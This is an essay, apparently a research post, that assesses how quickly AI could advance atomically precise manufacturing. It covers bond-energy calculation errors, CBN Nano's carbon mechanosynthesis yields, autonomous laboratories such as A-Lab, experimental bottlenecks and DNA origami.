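Measured bond energies are a more direct test. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, compared ten functionals with them, including Skala and a new learned functional of their own. A human-designed functional had the smallest average error, 0.064 eV. The learned ones had average errors of about 0.07 to 0.08 eV, and B3LYP, an older functional that is still widely used, had one of 0.16 eV. The newer version of Skala, which had more training data, did much better than its predecessor on the standard problems but slightly worse on measured bonds. That slight decline may mean little, but it is a reason not to judge progress from one benchmark.

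There is a strong argument that, for stable molecules, an AI with enough computers can calculate its own training data instead of waiting for laboratories to measure it, an advantage that protein folding never had. The argument is weaker for breaking bonds, because CCSD(T) starts from a single arrangement of the electrons, and in a stretched bond several arrangements can matter at once. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025) uses a neural network to represent the electrons directly and avoids that starting point, but its reference calculations for breaking bonds covered only five molecules. Even when no bonds are breaking, the errors left in CCSD(T) are not always negligible, according to *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026).

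We can't always tell from measurements which calculation is right, either. For titanium hydride, a molecule of two atoms, *Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (2026) found that published measurements of the bond energy fall into two groups about 0.5 eV apart. But metals like titanium are especially difficult. For lithium hydride and for a bonded pair of oxygen and hydrogen, nearly all measurements and calculations agree to within chemical accuracy. A fabricator made of carbon and hydrogen would avoid the worst of these disagreements.

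### Designing with a margin

Engineers seldom predict everything about a product. They choose materials and shapes they understand, then make the parts stronger than the calculations require. Drexler's exploratory engineering depends on this practice. He writes in AI Prospects that "molecular dynamics code can easily model the required nanoscale machinery."

For stiff parts that keep their bonds, this is a good argument, because many kinds of error are harmless if the designer leaves enough room for them. By the formula given earlier, an arm whose tip has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, against a positioning tolerance of about 0.1 nanometres. If the calculation overstated the stiffness by a factor of two, the wobble would grow to only 0.03 nanometres, and the designer could prevent even that increase by making the arm twice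 as stiff.

Reactions are less forgiving because energy enters through an exponential. If two reactions compete, and differ mainly in the height of their barriers, then

right outcomes ÷ wrong outcomes ≈ e^(difference in barriers ÷ *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*)

At room temperature, a 0.1 eV error in the energy difference changes this ratio by a factor of nearly 50. An arm 50 times softer than intended would also be useless, but engineers rarely misjudge stiffness by that much.

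A designer can still allow for computational error by choosing reactions with a margin. For the right outcome to be a million times more common than the wrong one at room temperature, their barriers have to differ by about 0.36 eV. Adding a margin of 0.14 eV, twice the typical error of a good density functional on bond energies, raises the required difference to 0.5 eV. Present methods can identify a reaction that meets this requirement, so a designer who is free to choose the reaction doesn't need chemical accuracy.

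Designers may not be able to choose their reactions freely. A fabricator needs reactions to load its tools, build with them and restore them afterwards, and each reaction needs a margin over every alternative, including those the designer has not thought of. If the list of workable reactions is as short as Smalley expected, there may be no reaction with a comfortable margin for some essential step. Surfaces that rearrange cause a similar problem, because an accurate calculation may start from the wrong structure.

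### Designing proteins

Drexler proposed in 1981 that designers choose predictable designs, and this approach has worked best with proteins. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a typical error of about 0.1 nanometres. Newer programs also design proteins. They propose a shape for a given job, find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and use a structure predictor to discard doubtful designs before anyone makes them.

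BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. When its developers tested the designs in the laboratory, between 10 and 100 percent attached, depending on the target. At a 10 percent success rate, a laboratory that tests 30 designs has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that works. An AI designing protein parts would still need experiments to find out which ones work, but it could test many at once and would need few rounds.

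But a protein that only attaches to a target is easier to design than one that builds with it. A protein that guides a reaction has to hold the reacting molecules in position while it flexes, and mechanosynthesis can tolerate an error of no more than 0.1 nanometres. Designers would also have to predict the reaction, which again requires accurate bond energies. AI's success with proteins therefore doesn't show that the later steps on Drexler's route, which involve stiffer materials and new reactions, will be as easy.

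### Two bonds that are almost equally strong

Two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, provide an unusually direct test of whether calculation can predict mechanosynthesis. Their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. The company's molecular tool is a small cage of atoms, with a pair of carbon atoms bonded to a germanium atom at one corner. When the tool approaches a silicon surface, the pair also bonds to a silicon atom. As the tool withdraws, one of these two bonds has to break. The carbon stays on the surface if the germanium bond breaks, but leaves with the tool if the silicon bond breaks.

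*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports calculated energies of 5.213 eV for the germanium-carbon bond and 5.184 eV for the silicon-carbon bond, a difference of 0.029 eV. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.200 and 5.139 eV, a difference of 0.061 eV. The germanium bond is slightly stronger in both calculations, so a simple comparison suggests that the tool should keep its carbon.

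Neither paper relies on that comparison, and the calculations are too uncertain to justify doing so. Cowie and colleagues used a functional related to a later one that missed measured bond energies by 0.07 eV on average in tests by Kulaev and colleagues. Some of the error probably cancels, because the two bonds are similar. But the calculated strength of the silicon bond differs by 0.045 eV between the two papers, which is more than the difference between the two bonds in the first paper. Both teams calculated it for small stand-in molecules rather than the complete surface.

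The outcome is uncertain because the calculation can't reliably determine which bond is stronger, not because of heat. Both teams worked mainly at 4 kelvin, where *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is only about 0.0003 eV, so a true difference of 0.03 eV would be more than eighty times larger. Even perfect bond energies might not be enough to predict which bond breaks, because pulling breaks whichever bond first reaches the greatest force it can bear. That depends on the direction of the pull and how each bond stretches, as well as the total energy needed to break it.

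In the experiments, the germanium bond usually broke. Cowie and colleagues covered a silicon surface with hydrogen and exposed two reactive sites, and the tool delivered its carbon to them as intended in 93 percent of cases. This figure may overstate the preference for breaking the germanium bond, because it may not count attempts in which the silicon bond broke first. After such an attempt, the tool would have returned to its earlier state, and the team's procedure was to approach again, a little closer, until something changed.

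Blue and colleagues had much less success on bare silicon, where the tool delivered its carbon only 54 percent of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Three bonds of about 2.2 to 2.6 eV hold each of these atoms in place. Together they are stronger than the bond to germanium, but they can break one at a time. A designer who compared only the two nearly equal bonds would not have predicted that silicon atoms would be pulled out. Covering the surface with hydrogen almost eliminated the problem, so the state of the surface mattered more than the tiny difference the calculation was meant to resolve.

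Cowie and colleagues also simulated the whole approach and withdrawal, using DFT for the reacting atoms and a less computationally demanding method for the rest. In the simulation, the germanium bond broke and the freed carbon pair tipped over onto the second reactive site, which matches the experiment. Because they published the simulation together with the result, it is better evidence that calculation can explain such a reaction than that it could have predicted one. Calculation gave a more reliable answer when they added a second pair to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The arrangement they identified was more than 2 eV lower in energy than any alternative they considered, a gap far larger than the likely error.

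Blue and colleagues then designed a tool to remove silicon atoms reliably, this time with a margin between the bond strengths. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to its carbon pair to 5.488 eV, 0.30 eV more than the silicon-carbon bond. They predicted that the tool would keep its carbon pair, and it pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They had also shortened the tool's legs, so the stronger bond may not be the only reason it worked. Still, the two bonds now differed enough for a rough calculation to predict the outcome, whereas before they had been too close. Delivering carbon as predictably would require a tool whose bond to the carbon is clearly weaker than the silicon-carbon bond, but still strong enough to hold the carbon until the tool reaches its target.

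## How fast the remaining experiments can be run

An AI that designed its reactions with generous margins would still meet surprises, such as the silicon atoms that came away from the bare surface with CBN Nano Technologies' tool. It would then have to wait for laboratory experiments, and the wait would depend on how many it needed, how long each took, and how many could run at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there would be some waiting, but in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they argue that a fast thinker would work to shorten it, and they list several ways to do so.

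### Ways to need less laboratory time

An AI saves the most time when it can skip an experiment because a simulation or existing data already contains the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity. Einstein's theory correctly predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit and Newton's did not, so careful physicists had good reason to believe Einstein's before anyone made a new observation. This works only if the simulation is accurate enough or the existing data covers the question. Astronomers had centuries of records of Mercury's position, but mechanosynthesis has very few past results to reinterpret.

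If a test is unavoidable, a quicker one may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares count eight years before Einstein's theory was first tested on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. They point out that a civilisation that already had spaceflight could have tested it in less than a day with clocks on satellites. A quick test also has to measure the right thing. An engineer can heat a part to imitate years of wear in a few hours, but learns little if the heat causes damage that ordinary use never would.

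Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and errors are independent, the majority result of 21 tests is right about 99.9 percent of the time, and all 21 can run together. If all 21 samples come from the same contaminated bottle, the tests will probably all be wrong in the same way.

An AI could put several questions into one experiment and work out the answers afterwards. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a reaction. A chemist can number the ingredients in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare one mixture for each digit, containing every ingredient whose number has a 1 in that place. The pattern of spoiled mixtures gives the number of the harmful ingredient, so ten tests are enough instead of 1,000. But this method is unreliable if two ingredients are to blame, or if one does harm only in the presence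 of another. Yudkowsky and Soares think messy results are worth accepting when analysis is easy. Often they will be, but analysis can't distinguish between two causes that would have produced exactly the same result.

Building faster equipment is the most ambitious item on the list. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately from a laboratory. Another bacterium might respond to radio signals, so that the AI could direct it without waiting for people to carry out instructions. Such equipment takes time to develop, so it saves time overall only when many experiments remain. A machine that takes 100 days to build, and shortens a test from a day to an hour, has to run 105 tests in succession before it saves any time. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with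 improved methods and equipment. Because these improvements came late, the project still finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

An AI could sometimes skip an experiment by building something that works whatever the result would have been. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers did this with GPS satellites, giving them one clock that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. This is easy with two possibilities, but five uncertain features with ten possibilities each give 100,000 combinations. Designing a device that works in all of them may be harder than running the tests. The device could also fail if the truth is a possibility that nobody considered.

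### Tests that have to wait for each other

With 1,000 machines, a programme of 1,000 one-day tests can finish in a day if the tests are independent. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, the programme takes nearly three years, however many machines there are.

Most research falls somewhere in between and goes in rounds:

elapsed time = number of rounds × time per round

More machines can run more tests in each round, which sometimes reduces the number of rounds needed. Suppose a crystal forms only above a certain temperature, and a chemist wants to find that temperature among 1,000 possible settings. With one furnace, each test can halve the range, so the search takes ten rounds. With 31 furnaces, each round narrows the range 32-fold, so the search takes two rounds. With 1,000 furnaces, it takes one round.

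An AI with plenty of equipment could start later tests before it knew the earlier results, by running every test that those results might call for. If each test has two possible results, covering ten steps at once takes 1,023 tests, of which 1,013 turn out to be irrelevant. Covering twenty steps takes more than a million. This doesn't work when one step makes the physical tools for the next. If a protein machine has to build the parts of a stiffer machine, nobody can test the stiffer one until the protein machine works.

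OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins in a test tube, using the working parts of cells without the cells themselves. By running many tests in parallel, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Testing them one a day would have taken 99 years. The six rounds took six months, according to R&D World, so each took about a month on average.

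### What autonomous laboratories have done

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, became the best-known example in 2023. Its robots mix and bake ingredients, grind the product and examine it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave the lab a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Programs trained on published recipes suggested ways to make each compound, and another program proposed changes when an attempt failed.

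By the corrected figures, A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 targets. Only 30 percent of the recipes worked. Slow reactions caused 11 of the failed targets, and Szymanski and colleagues note that the robots held each sample at its baking temperature for just four hours. People made two more of the compounds by regrinding the failed products and baking them at higher temperatures.

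The original paper described the products as new materials, and other chemists objected. Leeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form. In a disordered crystal, several elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. The calculations could represent only ordered crystals, so a known disordered compound could be mistaken for a new ordered one.

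Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues then re-examined the X-ray data by hand and, in *Author Correction*, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Similar confusion has arisen since. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen program predicted would be ordered but that was disordered when chemists made it. Making samples faster with robots saves little time if people then need months to identify the samples.

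Later systems use language models to interpret results as well as to choose experiments. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of A-Lab built inside a sealed box of nitrogen, where robots can handle materials that air would ruin. The team used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions, which could make better batteries. One GPT-5 agent looked for odd results and tried to explain them, while others looked for patterns. When one compound conducted badly, the first agent proposed that its ingredients might not have fully reacted at 450°C. It raised the temperature to 500 and then 550°C, and a closely related compound conducted about three times as well.

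In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents kept a written explanation of what they were learning and revised it as results came in. In 18 experiments on thin crystalline films, the agents found that crystals formed only above a sharp temperature threshold and grew best between 650 and 690°C.

All these laboratories depended on people to set up the robots for a particular kind of work. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did much of this setup. The agents built a computer model of the laboratory from photographs, planned the robots' movements in it, and refined delicate steps on the real equipment using cameras and force sensors. Reasoning about every movement was too slow for chemistry, so once a procedure worked, the agents saved it as an ordinary program. The agents then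 ran a real experiment that made quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Elapsed time | Result | Human work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | 353 recipes | 17 days | 36 of 57 compounds made | checking the X-ray results |
| Nitrogen-filled A-Lab, 2025 | 352 samples, 263 of them self-driven | 53 days | success rate rose from 1 in 75 to 4 in 75 | designing the first 77 samples, sealing samples for X-rays |
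| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | over 36,000 mixtures | 6 months | protein 40 percent cheaper | choosing the problem and setting limits |
| Self-building laboratory, 2026 | one plate with 96 wells | 8 hours of incubation, plus handling | quantum dots made | supplying initial information, approving the plan |

The improvement in the nitrogen-filled laboratory could be due to chance. Even if the agents had learned nothing, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least four of the five successes would fall in the later group.

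That laboratory also processed only about seven samples a day, compared with 21 for the original A-Lab. Its robots needed about an hour and a quarter to prepare each sample and handle it after baking, but a heating cycle took 21 hours on average. The two furnaces held six samples each. More furnaces would have allowed more samples per cycle but would not have shortened the cycle. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than people would have had the equivalent of 24 years to think while waiting for one batch. It could probably have learned more from each batch than GPT-5 did. But Fei and colleagues found that their agents often explained results by the arrangement of metal atoms in the crystal, and the laboratory had no instrument that could check those explanations.

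People still have to deal with breakdowns. When a rack jams or a sample spills in A-Lab at night, a graduate student gets an alert and may try to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Language models can also cause failures. R&D World reported that in tests of AutoLabs, which turns plain-language requests into instructions for laboratory robots, the full physical robot completed only two of five experiments.

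### Speed-ups measured against people

Sisson reports that A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search that took five weeks instead of an estimated 60. The 60 weeks is a guess at how long conventional methods would have taken, and scientists on the project also corrected the computer's model by hand, using their knowledge of the chemistry.

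More careful comparisons usually count experiments rather than days. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published measurements of how many fewer experiments a learning program needs to reach the same result. The median reduction was sixfold, but the figures ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold, and most came from comparing the program with random selection. Scientists don't choose experiments at random, so these figures are of little use for estimating how much time an AI would save them.

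In one of the few comparisons with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while a program needed ten. In another, 50 chemists and a program tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, whose results had already been recorded. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments. The program had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. A superintelligence might start as well as the chemists and keep improving as the program did, but it would still have to do some experiments.

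The best evidence on elapsed time comes from biology and chemistry. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) report in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Another system, which handled 16 samples at once, did 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at an estimated half day each, these would have taken nearly a year, so the system was about 40 times as fast. Much of the difference between the two speedups probably comes from running experiments in parallel.

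Delays outside the experiment can matter just as much. An automated protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping, while ordinary methods would have taken six to twelve months. Its developers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to a week or two.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current AI could roughly double the speed of biomedical research. They think future AI might make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. At those rates, the ten-year programme described earlier, with six years of cognitive work and four of physical work, would take about eleven weeks. They warn that biology, equipment and human oversight could keep the real gains far below this, and the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that experiments could be sped up that much. Their estimate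 also leaves out replacing experiments with simulations, which is the first method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list.

Materials research already produces more designs than anyone knows how to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test of seven AI models, the best model found an average of four new materials per run by calculation. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. Fabricators that could build many structures from the same few reactions would remove much of this difficulty.

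### A fabricator as a research instrument

Drexler expects molecular fabrication to speed up experiments as well as production. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), he argued that programmable control of position "can enable fast experimental cycle times". With self-assembly, the components have to encode the structure, so a new design usually needs new components. A machine that places standard blocks according to instructions can make a different structure from the same supplies.

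Drexler's proposed machine resembles a 3D printer, but is 50 to 100 nanometres across and works in liquid. Light of three colours drives its motors, one set for each direction of movement. The machine moves a tool over a chosen site and makes it reactive. A building block about a nanometre wide then drifts in and bonds there. When all the sites for one kind of block are full, the operator replaces the liquid with one that contains the next kind. Drexler tentatively suggested one change every ten seconds. At that rate, a prototype that needed 100 changes would take about 17 minutes to build. By contrast, a laboratory that wants to test a new protein today has to order DNA, have cells or cell extracts make the protein, and purify it.

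A milligram would contain about a trillion of these machines. Under the same light they would all follow the same instructions, which is useful for making enough copies of a prototype to measure. But testing 1,000 designs at once would require 1,000 samples with separate lighting. The researcher would also have to check whether each prototype had come out as planned, which took far longer than 17 days in A-Lab's case. Fabricators might help with that check too, since Drexler's list of early products includes atomically precise probes and sensors. But fabricators would not shorten a test of whether a part survives for a year.

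None of this helps build the first machine. Drexler's plan calls for light-driven motors, stiff frames made of protein or DNA, and matching sets of building blocks and tools. Separate teams, or copies of an AI, could develop these parts at the same time, but the parts would have to work together before the machine could build anything. Later generations, with smaller blocks and stiffer materials, would follow one after another.

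Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes five generations to reach a powerful fabricator and that each needs twenty rounds of experiments. At a month per round, as in GPT-5's protein project, the programme takes more than eight years. If the first generation cuts later rounds to a day each, the other four generations take only 80 days, but the first still takes twenty months, nearly nine tenths of the new total.

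## Whether today's tools can build the first fabricator

The first generation dominates that example because there is no earlier fabricator to build it with. Someone has to build it using equipment that laboratories already have or could develop without a fabricator. The first machine can be crude, as long as the parts it makes are accurate enough to build a slightly better one.

Freitas and Merkle prefer to start with the scanning probe microscope, which can now carry out the right sort of chemistry, but only a few atoms at a time. Drexler prefers proteins and DNA because they assemble themselves by the trillion, though no one knows how to make them build anything stiff with atomic control.

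### A microscope with its parts exchanged

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and applies a small voltage. A tiny current crosses the gap and falls steeply as the gap widens, so a computer can use it to map the surface atom by atom. Researchers also use the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, then let in a gas that sticks only to the bare spots. They have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules land in random orientations, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The method has also placed only a few elements with atomic precision.

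The tip is a bigger problem. The result depends on its last few atoms, but researchers seldom know how those atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. This was part of the trouble Moriarty's team had with diamond.

CBN Nano Technologies got around it by swapping the two sides, so that the workpiece is the moving part. The workpiece is a silicon chip with a tiny pyramid on it, which is heated to give it a flat, clean top tens of nanometres across. The chip faces a flat silicon sample with tall molecules scattered over it. Each of these molecular tools has three legs that bond to the sample, a rigid cage, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. As the chip passes over an upright molecule, the molecule acts as the microscope's tip and images the pyramid's top. It can then react with the top. The chip then moves to a fresh molecule, which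 is used to check the result and can perform the next step.

Barrera and colleagues first tried to form crystalline silicon tips inside the microscope, and getting a good one took from a few hours to a month. They can reheat the new chips at least a dozen times, getting a clean surface each time. Better equipment removed a long wait, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but people needed time to develop that equipment.

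In the team's first chemical reaction, the tool pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip by mechanical motion alone. It removed an atom in 27 of 28 trials, but seven of those were the wrong atom, so it hit the target only 71 percent of the time. In the 28th trial, the tool apparently broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. When Barrera and colleagues removed a second atom to make a pair of bare sites, 21 of 24 attempts produced the intended pair. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 62 percent chance of getting both atoms right.

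### One carbon transfer

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues used the same arrangement to add carbon. Working in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, they first imaged the hydrogen-covered chip. They then used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a shallow trough between rows of silicon atoms, which left two sites ready to bond. Away from these sites, they applied a higher voltage to remove the iodine cap from the tool and expose a reactive carbon atom.

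The team aligns the tool with the middle of the pair and sets the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction. They bring the two surfaces together, pull them apart, and take another image. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper (less than half the length of the carbon pair), and continue in steps of that size until the carbon bonds to a silicon atom. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon and the tool usually breaks, although calculations can't reliably predict which of the two bonds is stronger. The free end of the carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the second site.

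The next image looks different because the molecule producing it has lost its carbon, so even before examining the workpiece, the team can tell that the tool has reacted. They then use a fresh molecule to take a close-up of the site. The microscope doesn't identify elements directly, so Cowie and colleagues inferred what they had made from strong but indirect evidence, by matching the images to simulated ones and ruling out other arrangements.

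They then repeated the transfer to build two bridges side by side, each a chain of four carbon atoms bonded to silicon at both ends. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Step | Successes | Yield | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on two bare sites | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
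| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each row counts only attempts that began with the previous structure in place. Multiplying the yields gives about a 70 percent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. The team also placed nine pairs of carbon atoms, 18 atoms in total, in the shape of an X. If each placement has a 93 percent chance of success, all nine would succeed on the first try only about half the time.

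The four-carbon bridges matter more than the X, because a carbon machine needs reactions that join carbon to carbon. Nobody had reported this structure on silicon before. The low yield of the last step could be partly chance, because there were only 32 attempts, but one particular wrong product appeared repeatedly at that step and no other. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have bonded to the neighbouring bridge, or that the new chain may have bonded to it instead of tipping over into place. Either problem would make denser structures harder to build, because every site would have more neighbours that might react.

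### How few mistakes a machine part allows

If every step has the same chance *p* of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. At 93 percent a step, a 100-step sequence succeeds about 0.07 percent of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts.

A useful part would need many more steps than that. Drexler's gear, with about 3,500 atoms, would take about 1,750 transfers if each one added two atoms. An even chance of building it without a fault would require an error rate of about 0.04 percent per transfer, because 0.9996¹⁷⁵⁰ is roughly one half. The present error rate of 7 percent is about 175 times that.

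These figures are too pessimistic because they assume no repairs, and the microscope can inspect the workpiece after every step. If the team could detect and undo every mistake, a 93 percent yield would be enough, and the gear would take only about 8 percent more transfers. If some mistakes were permanent, the team would still have a 50 percent chance of success if it could repair about 99.4 percent of all mistakes.

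Some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. In nine of Cowie and colleagues' 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site, and repairing that would take a different tool, one that puts hydrogen back. A mistake covered by later layers may be impossible to reach. The builder would therefore have to find nearly every mistake immediately and have a tool to repair each kind.

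Better tools can also prevent mistakes. The original tool had a 54 percent yield on bare silicon (107 of 197 attempts), so Blue and colleagues could rarely carry out more than about five planned steps in a row. Their redesigned silicon-removing tool worked in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms from the surface one by one, in an L shape. This improvement came from small changes to the molecule, which is good evidence that clever design can replace a lot of trial and error.

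A perfect score in 163 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8 percent. Showing that the rate was below 0.04 percent would take around 7,500 consecutive trials without a failure. The score also measures only whether the tool removed silicon. In some cases a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, where it could spoil a later step. Blue and colleagues showed they could pick up such an atom with another approach, which is a simple form of repair.

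### Which of Smalley's objections this answers

Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool would not release its atom in the right place. Cowie and colleagues' tools placed their carbon correctly in 327 of 351 attempts, so the objection fails for this reaction. The "fat fingers" problem did not prevent the reaction either, because the silicon crystal held the surrounding atoms in position and one tool was enough. The reactions also took place in a vacuum, without the water and enzymes that Smalley thought precise chemistry required.

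*Mechanosynthesis*, an article in the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that in these limited systems the finger problems have turned out to be matters of design. Cryonicists have a reason to welcome this, since they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, but the conclusion is fair. The article also makes clear how much is left to do.

Smalley's prediction that the list of workable reactions would be very short has held up better. CBN's papers add four reactions to it: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon, and joining one carbon pair to another. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company will next try carbon fragments that include hydrogen. These are harder to use because their two ends differ, so the tool must control which way round they land.

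None of the four reactions has yet made anything like diamond. Each carbon atom in the X and the bridges bonds to only two neighbours, whereas an atom inside a diamond bonds to four. To build a diamondoid part, the tools would have to add branches, close rings and then start a new layer on top. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That is only slightly out of date, since the bridges probably arch a little above the surface but are not machine parts.

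All three papers also come from a single company, which has applied for patents. Blue and colleagues haven't made their data public because they treat it as the company's intellectual property. The papers describe their methods and failures in detail, which makes them more credible, but another laboratory still needs to repeat the work.

### From a few reactions to a machine

A fabricator would need moving parts, and so far nobody has made a bearing, a motor or an arm by this method. It would also have to reload its tools. In CBN's experiments each tool molecule delivers its carbon once, and then another that has landed the right way up must be found for the chip. A gear of 3,500 atoms would use up 1,750 molecules. This is no great obstacle for a demonstration, since the sample holds many molecules, but a factory could not depend on having new ones deposited whenever it ran out.

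Working in the cold may be less of a problem than it seems, because a fabricator could run at low temperature and make products for use at room temperature, just as chips made using vacuums and furnaces are used in ordinary conditions. The silicon-removing tool worked at 77 kelvin, and by the wobble formula given earlier, it would move only about twice as much at room temperature. But the carbon transfers all took place at 4 kelvin. Warmth also lets loose atoms move across a surface and react in the wrong places, which the formula doesn't account for.

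Speed is a harder problem. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), a survey by many research groups, calls the older way of patterning silicon with a tunnelling microscope "very slow and serial" and rejects it for commercial-scale production. A single tip that placed a million atoms a second would still need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon.

But the first fabricator could weigh far less than a gram. A billion carbon atoms packed as in diamond would make a cube less than 180 nanometres across, which might be big enough for a crude machine. CBN's papers don't give a time per transfer, so the table uses three invented times. It also assumes that one microscope works without breaks or mistakes and moves two atoms per transfer.

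| Time per transfer | Gear of 3,500 atoms | Machine of a billion atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 days | 9,500 years |
| 1 second | 29 minutes | 16 years |
| 0.01 seconds | 18 seconds | 58 days |

At ten minutes a transfer, 10,000 microscopes could make the parts for the larger machine in about a year, though someone would still have to move the parts together and join them. At a hundredth of a second a transfer, one microscope might be enough. How soon the direct route could produce a fabricator depends heavily on how long an automated instrument would take for each transfer.

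Electron microscopes can also move atoms, by hitting them with a narrow beam. In the *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, Utkarsh Pratiush, Gerd Duscher and Sergei Kalinin explain that people have mostly done this by hand, one beam position at a time, at seconds per step. They think the instruments could manage hundreds of steps a second if software interpreted the images and steered the beam. An AI would be well suited to that job. But the beam works by disturbing atoms that are already there, and researchers don't yet understand the resulting reactions well enough to control them reliably. This work is therefore better evidence about the benefits of automation than about mechanosynthesis.

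CBN's method would be harder to accelerate because so much of the procedure is imaging. The team takes an image after every approach, and then has to find and position a fresh molecule. A computer could recognise a successful transfer immediately, but the microscope would still need time to scan. Taking fewer images would save time, but it is safe only if mistakes are rare. A tool that failed once in 10,000 transfers would therefore also be faster, because the builder could check for errors much less often.

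### Machines made of DNA

DNA avoids the problem of making enough copies. In DNA origami, a long strand of around 7,000 chemical letters folds into a planned shape when short strands stick to chosen places along it. All the copies fold at the same time. A single small batch yields about a trillion, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024). Researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way.

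These DNA structures are atomically precise in the sense that the designer decides which atom bonds to which, but they bend and shake, so their atoms don't stay in exact positions. The places where a designer can attach something are also far apart. Shvydun and colleagues give about 200 such points on a typical flat origami of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, which puts neighbouring points roughly seven nanometres apart, or about 45 times the length of a carbon-carbon bond. DNA can bring two components close together, but something more precise would have to line them up for a reaction.

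DNA parts can also move together. *DNA-assembled nanoarchitectures with multiple components in regulated and coordinated motion* (2021) treats factories made of DNA as a serious goal, but describes machines that could match the motor proteins in cells as futuristic. The review *DNA origami* (2021) puts the method's useful range at 10 to 100 nanometres and expects larger products to need other materials too. Coatings of silica or metal can already make origami tougher, but they cover the whole surface, so the designer can't control where each atom of the coating goes.

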